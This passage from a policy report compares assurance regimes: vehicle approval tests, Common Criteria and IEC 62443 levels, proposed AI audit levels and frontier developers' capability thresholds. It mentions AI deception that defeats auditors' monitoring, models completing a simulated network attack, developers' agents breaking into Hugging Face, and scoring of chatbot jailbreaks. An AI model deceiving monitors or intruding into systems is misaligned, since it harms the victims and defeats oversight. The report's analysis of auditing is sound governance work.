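| Second model's driver | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |

So the crash at 4 metres is preventable under one model of a careful driver but not the other. The formula determines which answer applies to this cut-in, but it doesn't cover a car that cuts in and then brakes. In that case, a manufacturer and an authority could use different models and reach opposite conclusions.

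Neither model closely matches how people drive. Researchers ran both through 38 real near-crashes, all cut-ins, from a US study of everyday driving. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and crashed in some cases where they had not. The sample contains only drivers who avoided a crash, so it can't show how careful drivers perform overall. But a model of a careful driver should avoid at least the crashes that these drivers avoided.

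### What the tests can show

The approval tests follow these steps.

1. The manufacturer declares the system's limits, such as its maximum speed and how far ahead it can detect other road users.
2. The authority chooses the speeds, gaps and targets for the track tests. Under the first model, a cut-in is "difficult" if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the crash, and "unavoidable" if even 7.6 m/s² can't. The authority must include both kinds where they exist.
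3. The car drives the scenarios on a track. It must avoid the collisions that the binding limits cover. In unavoidable cases the authority checks that the system doesn't switch itself off or unreasonably change its behaviour.
4. The car drives on public roads, for at least 5 hours in heavy traffic and 10 in free-flowing traffic, or for 16 hours in total if it can't find enough of either.
5. For conditions that nobody tested, the authority relies on an audit of the manufacturer's documents and processes.

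Because the authority picks the combinations, a manufacturer can't simply tune the car to one published test. But a few successful runs are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If a car avoids the collision in ten cut-ins out of ten, the testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than 26% of the time. At the same confidence level, driving for 16 hours at 60 km/h (960 kilometres) without a crash rules out only crash rates above about one per 320 kilometres.

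Much of the assessment therefore depends on the audit. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of processes for managing safety from design to scrapping, and show that it follows them. It must also analyse hazards, monitor its cars in use and report critical incidents to the authority. An April 2026 proposal from OICA, the carmakers' association, would also have required authorities to share information about remedies with each other within 14 days (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

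### From listed manoeuvres to whole systems

Regulation No. 157 can list the main dangers because it applies to simple roads and one driving task. A driverless taxi in a city meets cyclists, roadworks and people who step out between parked cars, so no short list would cover the dangers. Newer rules require the manufacturer to find the relevant situations and argue that the car handles them.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, combines the two approaches. The European Commission states in the recitals that the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use. In Compliance's *EU Commission Issues Rules for Automated Driving Systems* (2022) describes Annex II as performance requirements for various scenarios and operating conditions. Annex III covers how authorities check them, through an audit of the safety management system, tests and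 reporting from cars in use. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria for residual risk, but the regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on EU accident data. In 2026 the European Union added an annex with separate specifications for automated valet parking.

The global rules go further in this direction. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which countries write into their own law. A UN Regulation enters into force on the date it specifies, except for parties that have objected or opted out, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

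Manufacturers must run a safety management system, validate the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on the cars after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Connected Automated Driving reports that the January draft required a car to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

| | UN Regulation No. 157 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Global rules of 2026 |
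|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Authority audits it | Authority audits it | Required |
| Argument that the car is safe | Safety concept and hazard analysis | Safety concept and hazard analysis | Full safety case |
| Tests | Listed track and road scenarios, with simulation as a supplement | Scenarios that depend on the use | Simulation, track and road |
| Reporting from cars in use | Critical incidents | Required | Required |
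| Numerical limit | Fixed formulas for some manoeuvres | Indicative death rate | Comparison with a careful driver |

Descriptions of the global rules conflict. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* refers to "outcome-focused safety standards". In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Professor Siddartha Khastgir refers to "uniform performance requirements". But the session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs describe drafts that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria.

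The classification test from the start of this report supports the session reports, because two cars could both pass and still respond very differently to the same cut-in if their makers modelled the careful driver differently. The comparison with a human is worded as a performance requirement, but its effect depends on how strictly authorities examine the evidence. A guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as due for a September 2026 session, is meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

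In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles that holds authorised vehicles to at least the safety level of "careful and competent" human drivers. That phrase is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists draft principles on vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the statement to reach Parliament in 2027 and says it will also inform the monitoring of vehicles already on the road.

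### How many miles would prove it

Suppose a car's true rate of fatal crashes is *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, testers need enough miles that a car with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* = 3 ÷ *r*

Human drivers in the US have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule an automated system would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it matches them. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

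Any death along the way raises the distance.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

A car that is safer than a human driver can easily fail a test that requires 300 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of passing, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are far more frequent than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate.

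Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had found a similar limit for software in general in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one are only about even. A failure-free test therefore supports a claim of roughly one failure in the length of time tested, and stronger claims need other evidence.

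The EU's indicative figure is fewer than one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing that a system meets it takes 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour. No manufacturer could drive that far before its first sale. Only cars already in use can cover that distance, which is a good reason to combine audits and scenario tests with in-service reporting.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, reported 96 million miles without a human driver by June 2025 and 127 million by September 2025. At that quarter's pace it would pass 300 million in early 2027. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, estimated that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers have on comparable roads. This is strong evidence about injuries, though outsiders should check the choice of comparison.

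In September 2025 the record was still too short to show whether the death rate was lower than that of human drivers. Even with no deaths at all, 127 million miles would show only that the rate is below 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the national human rate. The miles also come from many software versions, and the next update may not drive as well as the earlier ones.

### Which human, and which crashes

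If a regulator compares automated cars with human drivers, it doesn't have to choose an acceptable number of deaths. French railways similarly judge a new system against an existing one. The comparison also gives engineers quantities to work with, such as reaction time and braking. But "as safe as a human" can mean several things.

Regulation No. 157 uses two benchmarks for human driving. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle, but elsewhere requires the manufacturer to show that risk won't increase compared with "manually driven" vehicles, which include those driven by people who are drunk, tired or on the phone. Crashes involving a drunk driver account for about 30% of US road deaths, so leaving them out would lower a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles to roughly 0.84. The distance a system would have to drive without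 a death to demonstrate that it matches this rate would rise from 250 million miles to about 360 million.

The UK government has chosen the stricter reading. Its press release, published on Wired-Gov as *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), promises a higher standard than the average human driver. This is harder to measure because national statistics don't include how carefully people drove. They can provide an average crash rate, but a careful driver's rate has to come from a model or a set of assumptions, and the two models in Regulation No. 157 give different results for a simple cut-in.

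People also disagree about which crashes to count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. This crash is included in a count of all fatal crashes involving Waymo cars but not in a count of preventable ones, because even a careful driver stopped in that line could not have avoided it. Counting only preventable crashes seems fairer, but someone has to judge each case, and the company holds most of the data. It can also hide a real problem, because a car that brakes sharply for no reason may be hit from behind repeatedly without legally being at fault.

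RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers "risk masking important differences". Suppose that human drivers kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians over some distance, and automated cars kill 10 occupants and 60 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths rise by 50%. Regulation No. 157 requires the manufacturer to show that risk does not increase overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The second is much harder to show from mileage. Pedestrians are nearly a fifth of US road deaths, so showing that automated cars kill them at no higher a rate than human drivers do would take more than 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death.

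## Assurance levels that combine process and product requirements

Type approval of an automated car combines track tests with an audit of the manufacturer, but it doesn't grade how thorough either was. Two security schemes do give grades: Common Criteria, for IT products such as operating systems and smart cards, and IEC 62443, for the control systems that run factories and power stations. Both assess the product and how its maker developed it. A Common Criteria level grades how closely evaluators checked the product, while an IEC 62443 security level grades the protection the product offers, so buyers who confuse the two can mistake a thorough check for strong protection.

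### How Common Criteria works

Agencies from twelve countries contributed to the 2022 edition of Common Criteria, which is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. ISO (2026) lists a new edition of the part on assurance levels, dated April 2026. A manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The scheme has four main ingredients:

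- The *security target* is the manufacturer's description of the product under evaluation. It gives the exact version, the threats, the assumed surroundings and the security requirements.
- A *protection profile* is a reusable set of requirements for a type of product, which a security target can claim to meet.
- *Functional requirements* state what the product must do, such as record failed logins.
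- *Assurance requirements* state what evidence the manufacturer must supply and what the evaluators must do with it.

The stroke software's security target might state that the program sends alerts only to specialists on a list and records each alert. Evaluators would check both claims but not how many strokes the model finds, because the target includes no claim about that.

An *evaluation assurance level* (EAL) is a ready-made package of assurance requirements. It combines process requirements, such as controls on who can change the code, with tests of the product. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels.

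| Level | Official name | What it adds | Attacker the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests and a search for publicly known flaws | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer's design information and test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Wider test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic |
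| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A more detailed design and a look at part of the source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally verified designed and tested | A partly formal description of the design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal specification, and confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

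EAL4 is the highest level that a company can probably afford for an existing product line. EAL7 is currently practical only for products with a few tightly focused security functions. Moving from EAL2 to EAL3, or from EAL6 to EAL7, requires more evidence but doesn't raise the strength of the attacker that the product must resist.

Under the scheme's evaluation manual, evaluators score an attack by the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, the inside knowledge and access needed, and the equipment. If the easiest attack on a product takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4 points), with public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer (no points), it scores 10. That score must be at least 10 for the product to withstand a basic attacker and 14 for an enhanced-basic one, so this product could pass at EAL3 but would fail at EAL4. If the attack took two months (7 points) and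 needed restricted design documents (3 points), it would score 16 and the product could pass at EAL4.

A higher level involves stronger attacks, but only on the functions listed in the security target and under the conditions assumed there, so two products at EAL4 can offer completely different protection.

### Windows 2000 at level 4

Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars on the Windows 2000 evaluation, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Windows 2000 received its EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Its security target claimed conformance with the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and threats from accidental or casual misuse. According to a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005),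 the profile covers networked computers only if the whole network operates under the same constraints and within a single management domain. A computer on the open internet doesn't meet that condition.

The best-known criticism comes from *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* by Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University. He argued that Microsoft had paid for documents showing that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements. He also thought an EAL4 rating reflected paperwork and gave no information about the quality of the software. *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list post by Shapiro (2002), added that the Common Criteria community modestly exaggerated what each level achieved because it feared people would see assurance as impossibly difficult. He described this as a form of "grade inflation".

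Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that people often overstate what an EAL says about a product's security, and that protection profiles are optional. His reply is a better defense of the standard than of how people advertised the certificate. Shapiro's criticism of the profile is convincing, but his criticism of the evaluation goes too far. Evaluators at EAL4 examine part of the source code and try to break the product.

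In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was still accurate, because a hostile network was outside the profile's assumptions. But a buyer who took "EAL4" to mean "fairly secure" would have been wrong about the threat that mattered most. A university course, METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*, recommends writing the rating as "CAPP/EAL4", from which a buyer can at least see that there is a second document to read.

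The certificate also applied only to Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one named hotfix, according to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*. Windows XP had already been on sale for a year when it was issued, and customers who installed later security fixes were no longer running the certified configuration.

### Profiles for one type of product

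The countries in the recognition agreement moved away from general levels in 2014. They had accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4, but now accept them only up to EAL2 unless the product meets a *collaborative protection profile*. International groups of manufacturers, laboratories and government agencies write each profile for one type of product, such as network devices, and specify the tests that evaluators must run.

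Some profiles require *exact conformance*, a rule that the 2022 edition includes in the standard itself. The evaluation may not go beyond the profile's scope, so a manufacturer can't claim extra functions or a higher assurance level. This is close to a shared pass threshold. Buyers lose the grade but can compare products that passed the same tests. The reasoning is the same as for a separate standard for stroke software.

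The European Union's EUCC scheme, which is based on Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on how hard the evaluators tried to break the product. The vulnerability analysis at EAL1 to EAL3 corresponds to "substantial", and that at EAL4 and above corresponds to "high". A buyer can learn more about a product's resistance to attack from these levels than from an EAL number, but a product with a narrow security target could still earn "high".

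EUCC certificates normally last up to five years, and the holder must monitor the product for new vulnerabilities. A manufacturer can also have its patching procedure certified with the product. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

### Security levels in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 defines its levels by the attacker's means, much as IEC 61508 defines integrity levels by failure rate. ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) counts the requirements that Part 4-2 of the standard sets for components, meaning individual devices and programs. The example in the last column is the rule for identifying human users.

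| Security level | Attacker | Requirements in total | Identifying users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or accidental misuse | 50 | People with the same role may share an account |
| SL2 | Deliberate, with few resources, generic skills and low motivation | 93 | Each person has an individual identity |
| SL3 | Deliberate, with moderate resources, skills in industrial systems and moderate motivation | 116 | Each person also needs more than one proof of identity |
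| SL4 | Deliberate, with extended resources and high motivation | 122 | As SL3 |

ISASecure argues that buyers should not accept less than SL2, because SL1 doesn't address deliberate attacks. For example, an SL1 device may leave a remote session open indefinitely, and an intruder could use it. ISASecure runs a certification programme for these products, so it gains when buyers set stricter requirements, but its argument follows from the definition of SL1.

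The levels are less precise than the descriptions of attackers suggest. SL4 adds only six requirements to SL3, although its attacker has far greater resources. Most of the requirements are for device features, such as individual accounts or checks on the origin of software. A device can have all of these features and still contain a programming error that lets an attacker in, so a security level is mainly a design requirement, even though it includes a performance claim.

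The standard also uses the scale in three ways. The owner of a plant assesses its risks and sets a *target* level for the system. Each component has a *capability* level, the protection it can provide when configured correctly. The *achieved* level is the one the installed system actually reaches. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* explains how owners use the target to choose components. Suppose a water company sets a target of SL2 and buys a controller with an SL2 capability, but its operators share one password. The system's achieved level for identifying users is then SL1 at best.

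Part 4-1 covers the manufacturer's development process. According to the test laboratory Applus+ Laboratories, it contains 47 process requirements and has four maturity levels. At the lowest level, the manufacturer hasn't fully documented its process. Maturity levels measure how consistently a manufacturer follows its process, so they are independent of the security level of any one product.

### One controller through both parts

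The AXC F 2152 is a programmable logic controller, a small computer that reads sensors and switches machines on and off. Its maker, Phoenix Contact, has certificates under both parts of the standard.

1. **Development process.** The certifier audits the way Phoenix Contact designs, tests and maintains its products. The company reached maturity level 3, which Phoenix Contact's *Next Level of Security* (2022) describes as processes that are repeatable and verifiable across the organisation. It must analyse threats such as tampering and stolen identities, in a defined setting that includes a locked cabinet.
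2. **Product features.** The certifier compares the controller with the Part 4-2 requirements and confirms a capability of SL2. The customer has to activate a security profile to get these functions. The controller has some SL3 features too, but the certificate doesn't cover them.
3. **Interpretation.** The two sides have to agree on what the requirements mean. The company's expert Stefan Hausmann told Manufacturing AUTOMATION (2022) that Part 4-2 often describes them "only in very general terms", so the work needed close collaboration with the certifier. A different certifier could read the same clause differently. iTeh Standards' *CLC/IEC TS 62443-6-2:2025* (2025) describes a newer evaluation method that is meant to make results repeatable.
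4. **Updates.** The product certificate covers a particular version of the controller's built-in software, or firmware. Phoenix Contact's *IEC 62443-4-2 compliance list* names version 2024.0 as certified and notes that the company released 2025.0 without certification. The next version it planned to certify was 2026.0.

In August 2026 the security advisory service CERT@VDE published *Improper Input Validation Vulnerabilities in PLCnext Firmware*, which describes flaws in firmware before version 2026.0.3, a range that includes the certified version 2024.0. An attacker could exploit them remotely without logging in, for instance to stop the controller working. An owner who kept version 2024.0 to preserve its certified status would also have kept the flaws.

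The process certificate is more useful at this point than the product certificate. It requires the manufacturer to check regularly whether software from other suppliers has known vulnerabilities, as CERT@VDE's *Multiple Linux component vulnerabilities fixed in latest AXC F x152 LTS release* (2022) explains. Phoenix Contact's *Vulnerabilities and exposures for PLCnext Control AXC F 2152* lists a release from 18 September 2026 that fixed more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Part 4-1 gives the owner some reason to expect updates, though it doesn't show that any particular update is safe.

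Phoenix Contact doesn't aim for SL4 because, as it explains in its article, it wants a controller with built-in security rather than a security concept with limited control functions. A manufacturer can reasonably decide that the highest level would make the product worse at its job, and a buyer with a lower target level is no worse off.

### What the buyer learns from each scheme

| | Common Criteria | IEC 62443 |
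|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the grade | Depth of the evaluation (EAL) | Protective features (security level) and consistency of the process (maturity level) |
| What the buyer must also read | The security target and its assumptions | The intended setting, and which settings to activate |
| Time and cost | Three years and millions of dollars for Windows 2000 | Two years between certified firmware versions in the Phoenix Contact example; manufacturers rarely publish costs |
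| After an update | The certificate stays with the old version unless the scheme covers the change | The product certificate stays with the old version; the process certificate still applies to the manufacturer |

Each figure on time and cost comes from a single company. Windows 2000 was unusually large and one of the early products evaluated at its level, so a firewall maker that uses a collaborative profile today would probably spend much less.

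There is also little evidence on whether certified products suffer fewer successful attacks. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported that the American Common Criteria scheme lacked performance measures and had difficulty documenting its effectiveness. Security researchers have no evidence as good as the matched comparison of injuries at workplaces with and without a safety certificate. Counting published vulnerabilities would be misleading, as counting disclosed AI incidents would, because careful companies report more.

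### Grading audits of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to its cost figures. It accompanied the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the policy researcher Miles Brundage. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a non-profit think tank working to make third-party audits of frontier AI effective and universal.

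| Level | Length and cost | Access for the auditors | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions through an interface, and a few internal documents | Abilities that only expert prompting reveals; practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals, training and test logs, and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs |
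| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and any process or decision | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought that AAL-1 was already achievable, that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, and that the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

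Like an EAL, an AAL grades confidence in the auditors' conclusion. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. "AAL-3" on its own therefore doesn't mean "safe", and a buyer has to read the audit's conclusion, just as a Windows customer needed to read the protection profile.

The proposal calls for a broader audit than Common Criteria does. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice, and they could also define their own criteria. At AAL-3 they could examine any area of concern. This would make it harder for a company to earn a high grade for a modest claim, as Windows did under Common Criteria, although best practice in a young field may itself be weak.

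It is also open to Shapiro's charge of grade inflation. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 engagements wouldn't count as audits under some standards in other fields, yet they treat them as the starting point for frontier AI auditing. They argue, fairly, that several weeks of outside testing is better than a company's own assessment. But a company could advertise "independently audited at AAL-1", and few customers would know that the auditors had taken its statements largely at face value.

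### What carries over to frontier models

The most useful feature of the security schemes for AI is that they grade the requirements separately from how thoroughly those requirements are checked. A hospital choosing stroke software could be told that the model flags at least 90% of blockages, and separately whether the evidence is the maker's own report or an independent test, and it needs both facts to judge the software.

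Scoring attackers would also be useful in AI standards, since it would make red teaming results from different companies easier to compare. Current models would do badly on the Common Criteria scale. Suppose a practised user (3 points) needs less than a day (no points) to get a chatbot to give forbidden instructions, using only public information and a laptop (no points). The attack scores 3, but a product withstands even a basic attacker only if successful attacks on it score at least 10. Requiring providers to publish their scores would be more realistic than setting a minimum of 10, and buyers could see whether the scores rose.

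IEC 62443 separates the security level a product can provide from the level the installed system achieves, and the same distinction would help companies that build products on someone else's model. The model provider could declare what its safeguards can do in a stated configuration, and the company that installs the model would remain responsible for what the finished system achieves.

Common Criteria evaluators start from a list of the target's security functions and trace each one to the design, the code and the tests. A frontier developer can write such a list for the software around the model, such as logins, activity records, filters and storage of the model's parameters, and evaluators could grade those parts with existing methods. The developer can't write one for the model itself, which may help with chemistry, impersonation or computer intrusion although nobody designed it to. Exact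 conformance would make this worse by stopping evaluators from pursuing an ability that nobody anticipated when writing the profile.

Without a list of product requirements, an assurance level can only describe how thorough the evaluation was. Brundage and colleagues give a suitably modest example of an AAL-1 conclusion, in which a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. More time and access would strengthen such a conclusion, but wouldn't produce the kind of result that EAL7 gives for a small, formally verified product. Assurance is also harder when a model is connected to other software. Common Criteria has packages for products made of several evaluated components, but an AI agent may use tools that its developer has never seen.

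Updates are the other weak point. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to specify the model version, safety settings and release route it depends on, and to be downgraded automatically after a material change. This is stricter than leaving an old certificate in place after a firmware update. However, they concede that there is no agreed definition yet of a material change in an AI system, and developers may change a model's behaviour far more often than a controller's firmware is updated.

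If every new model counts as material, a developer that releases six models a year would pay a total of $1.8 million to $3.6 million for AAL-1 audits, about as much as the paper estimates for continuous auditing at the higher levels. An AAL-2 audit that takes several months might finish after the next model is on sale. For developers that release this often, a standing team of auditors could make more sense than repeated certificates, provided someone other than the developer pays the team.

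## Writing capability and risk thresholds for frontier models

An auditor can check whether a frontier developer kept to its limits only after someone has set them, and so far developers have mostly set their own. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to "set out thresholds" beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies defined such limits by what a model can do. These limits are called *capability thresholds*, and crossing one triggers further safeguards or a halt. A *risk threshold* instead limits the expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity.

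Capability and risk thresholds work somewhat differently from pass thresholds. Stroke software that misses too many blockages fails its test and stays off the market. A frontier model that crosses a capability threshold hasn't failed a test, but its developer now has to do more. A standard therefore needs to set the threshold and, separately, state what the developer must achieve once a model reaches it.

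### The companies' current thresholds

The table compares the thresholds of three companies, using wording mostly collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's weapons and research entries come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Risk | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
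|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | *High*: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws. *Critical*: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Chemical and biological weapons | *Known weapons*: significantly helps people with basic technical training. *Novel weapons*: replaces scarce expert knowledge | *High*: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. *Critical*: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the work without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
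| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

Google DeepMind's thresholds for attacks and weapons depend on the harm that would result, while OpenAI's depend on the model's abilities. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A model that helps as much as the best one from 2023 would add nothing over Anthropic's baseline but might add a good deal over OpenAI's.

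Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold often requires judgement. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached the High level for biology, but treated it as High anyway. Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic later found its threshold for novel weapons hard to apply. Until May 2026 the threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that, read literally, this wording covered many existing models, which it had not intended. Anthropic (2026) then revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision raised the capability required, so that a model now has to replace knowledge that perhaps a few hundred specialists have. It also lowered the level of harm, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19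 to damage comparable with it or worse. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the revision corrected a bad definition or delayed reaching a threshold that had become inconvenient.

### The cyber category that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as an ability that might need a threshold, but didn't define the threshold or its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the category. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

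Two models released in April 2026 show the practical difference. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model in the published results had completed it. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards and started a programme of access for trusted users. Anterola and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, though stronger, triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

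A developer can have safeguards without having a threshold. Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the company keeps separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the policy. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't predict when Anthropic will act or check whether it should have acted.

OpenAI's thresholds have since had visible consequences. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, designated a new model, Astra, as OpenAI's first at the Critical cyber level, which requires stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its use of computing power. The threshold may not be the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to both the evidence about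 Astra and the intrusion at Hugging Face.

By November OpenAI had added a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that at each review the company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI again decides for itself what is sufficient, but the reviews start well before release, in the period when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

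### Outside grades and the EU Code of Practice

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has graded the frameworks of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the method, which scores each framework on 65 criteria covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The criteria are adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

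| Framework | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Many also reserved discretion over important decisions, for instance by saying they "may consider" a pause. xAI's case shows how little a self-imposed threshold may bind a company. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyber ability, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer included them.

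The grades measure what a company promises in writing, not whether it keeps those promises or sets sensible thresholds, so a company could score well with a threshold that is far too high. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI also graded Anthropic's policy before the February rewrite, so the 34% no longer describes the policy in force. The finding on risk tolerance is more robust than the ranking because it applies to all twelve companies.

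The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a more definite structure. Providers of the most capable models can sign it to show compliance with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable *risk tiers* based on model capabilities, and may also use other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Signatories must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The Code names cyber offence as one of these risks, so Anthropic, a signatory, must address it in Europe even though its own policy has no cyber threshold.

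The signatory still chooses the level. One company could set its next cyber tier at 1 successful attack in 10 on the simulated network, and another at 8 in 10. Both tiers are measurable, and both companies could conform while releasing very different models. The draft European standard on risk management has the same weakness, since it holds providers only to criteria they set themselves.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

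Koessler and colleagues think that developers should start from the harm. A capability threshold on its own doesn't explain why a model becomes too dangerous at that point and not a little earlier. They recommend the following order:

1. Define a risk threshold, for example that the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage with the model must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.
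2. Build a risk model, which traces the steps from the model's abilities to the harm.
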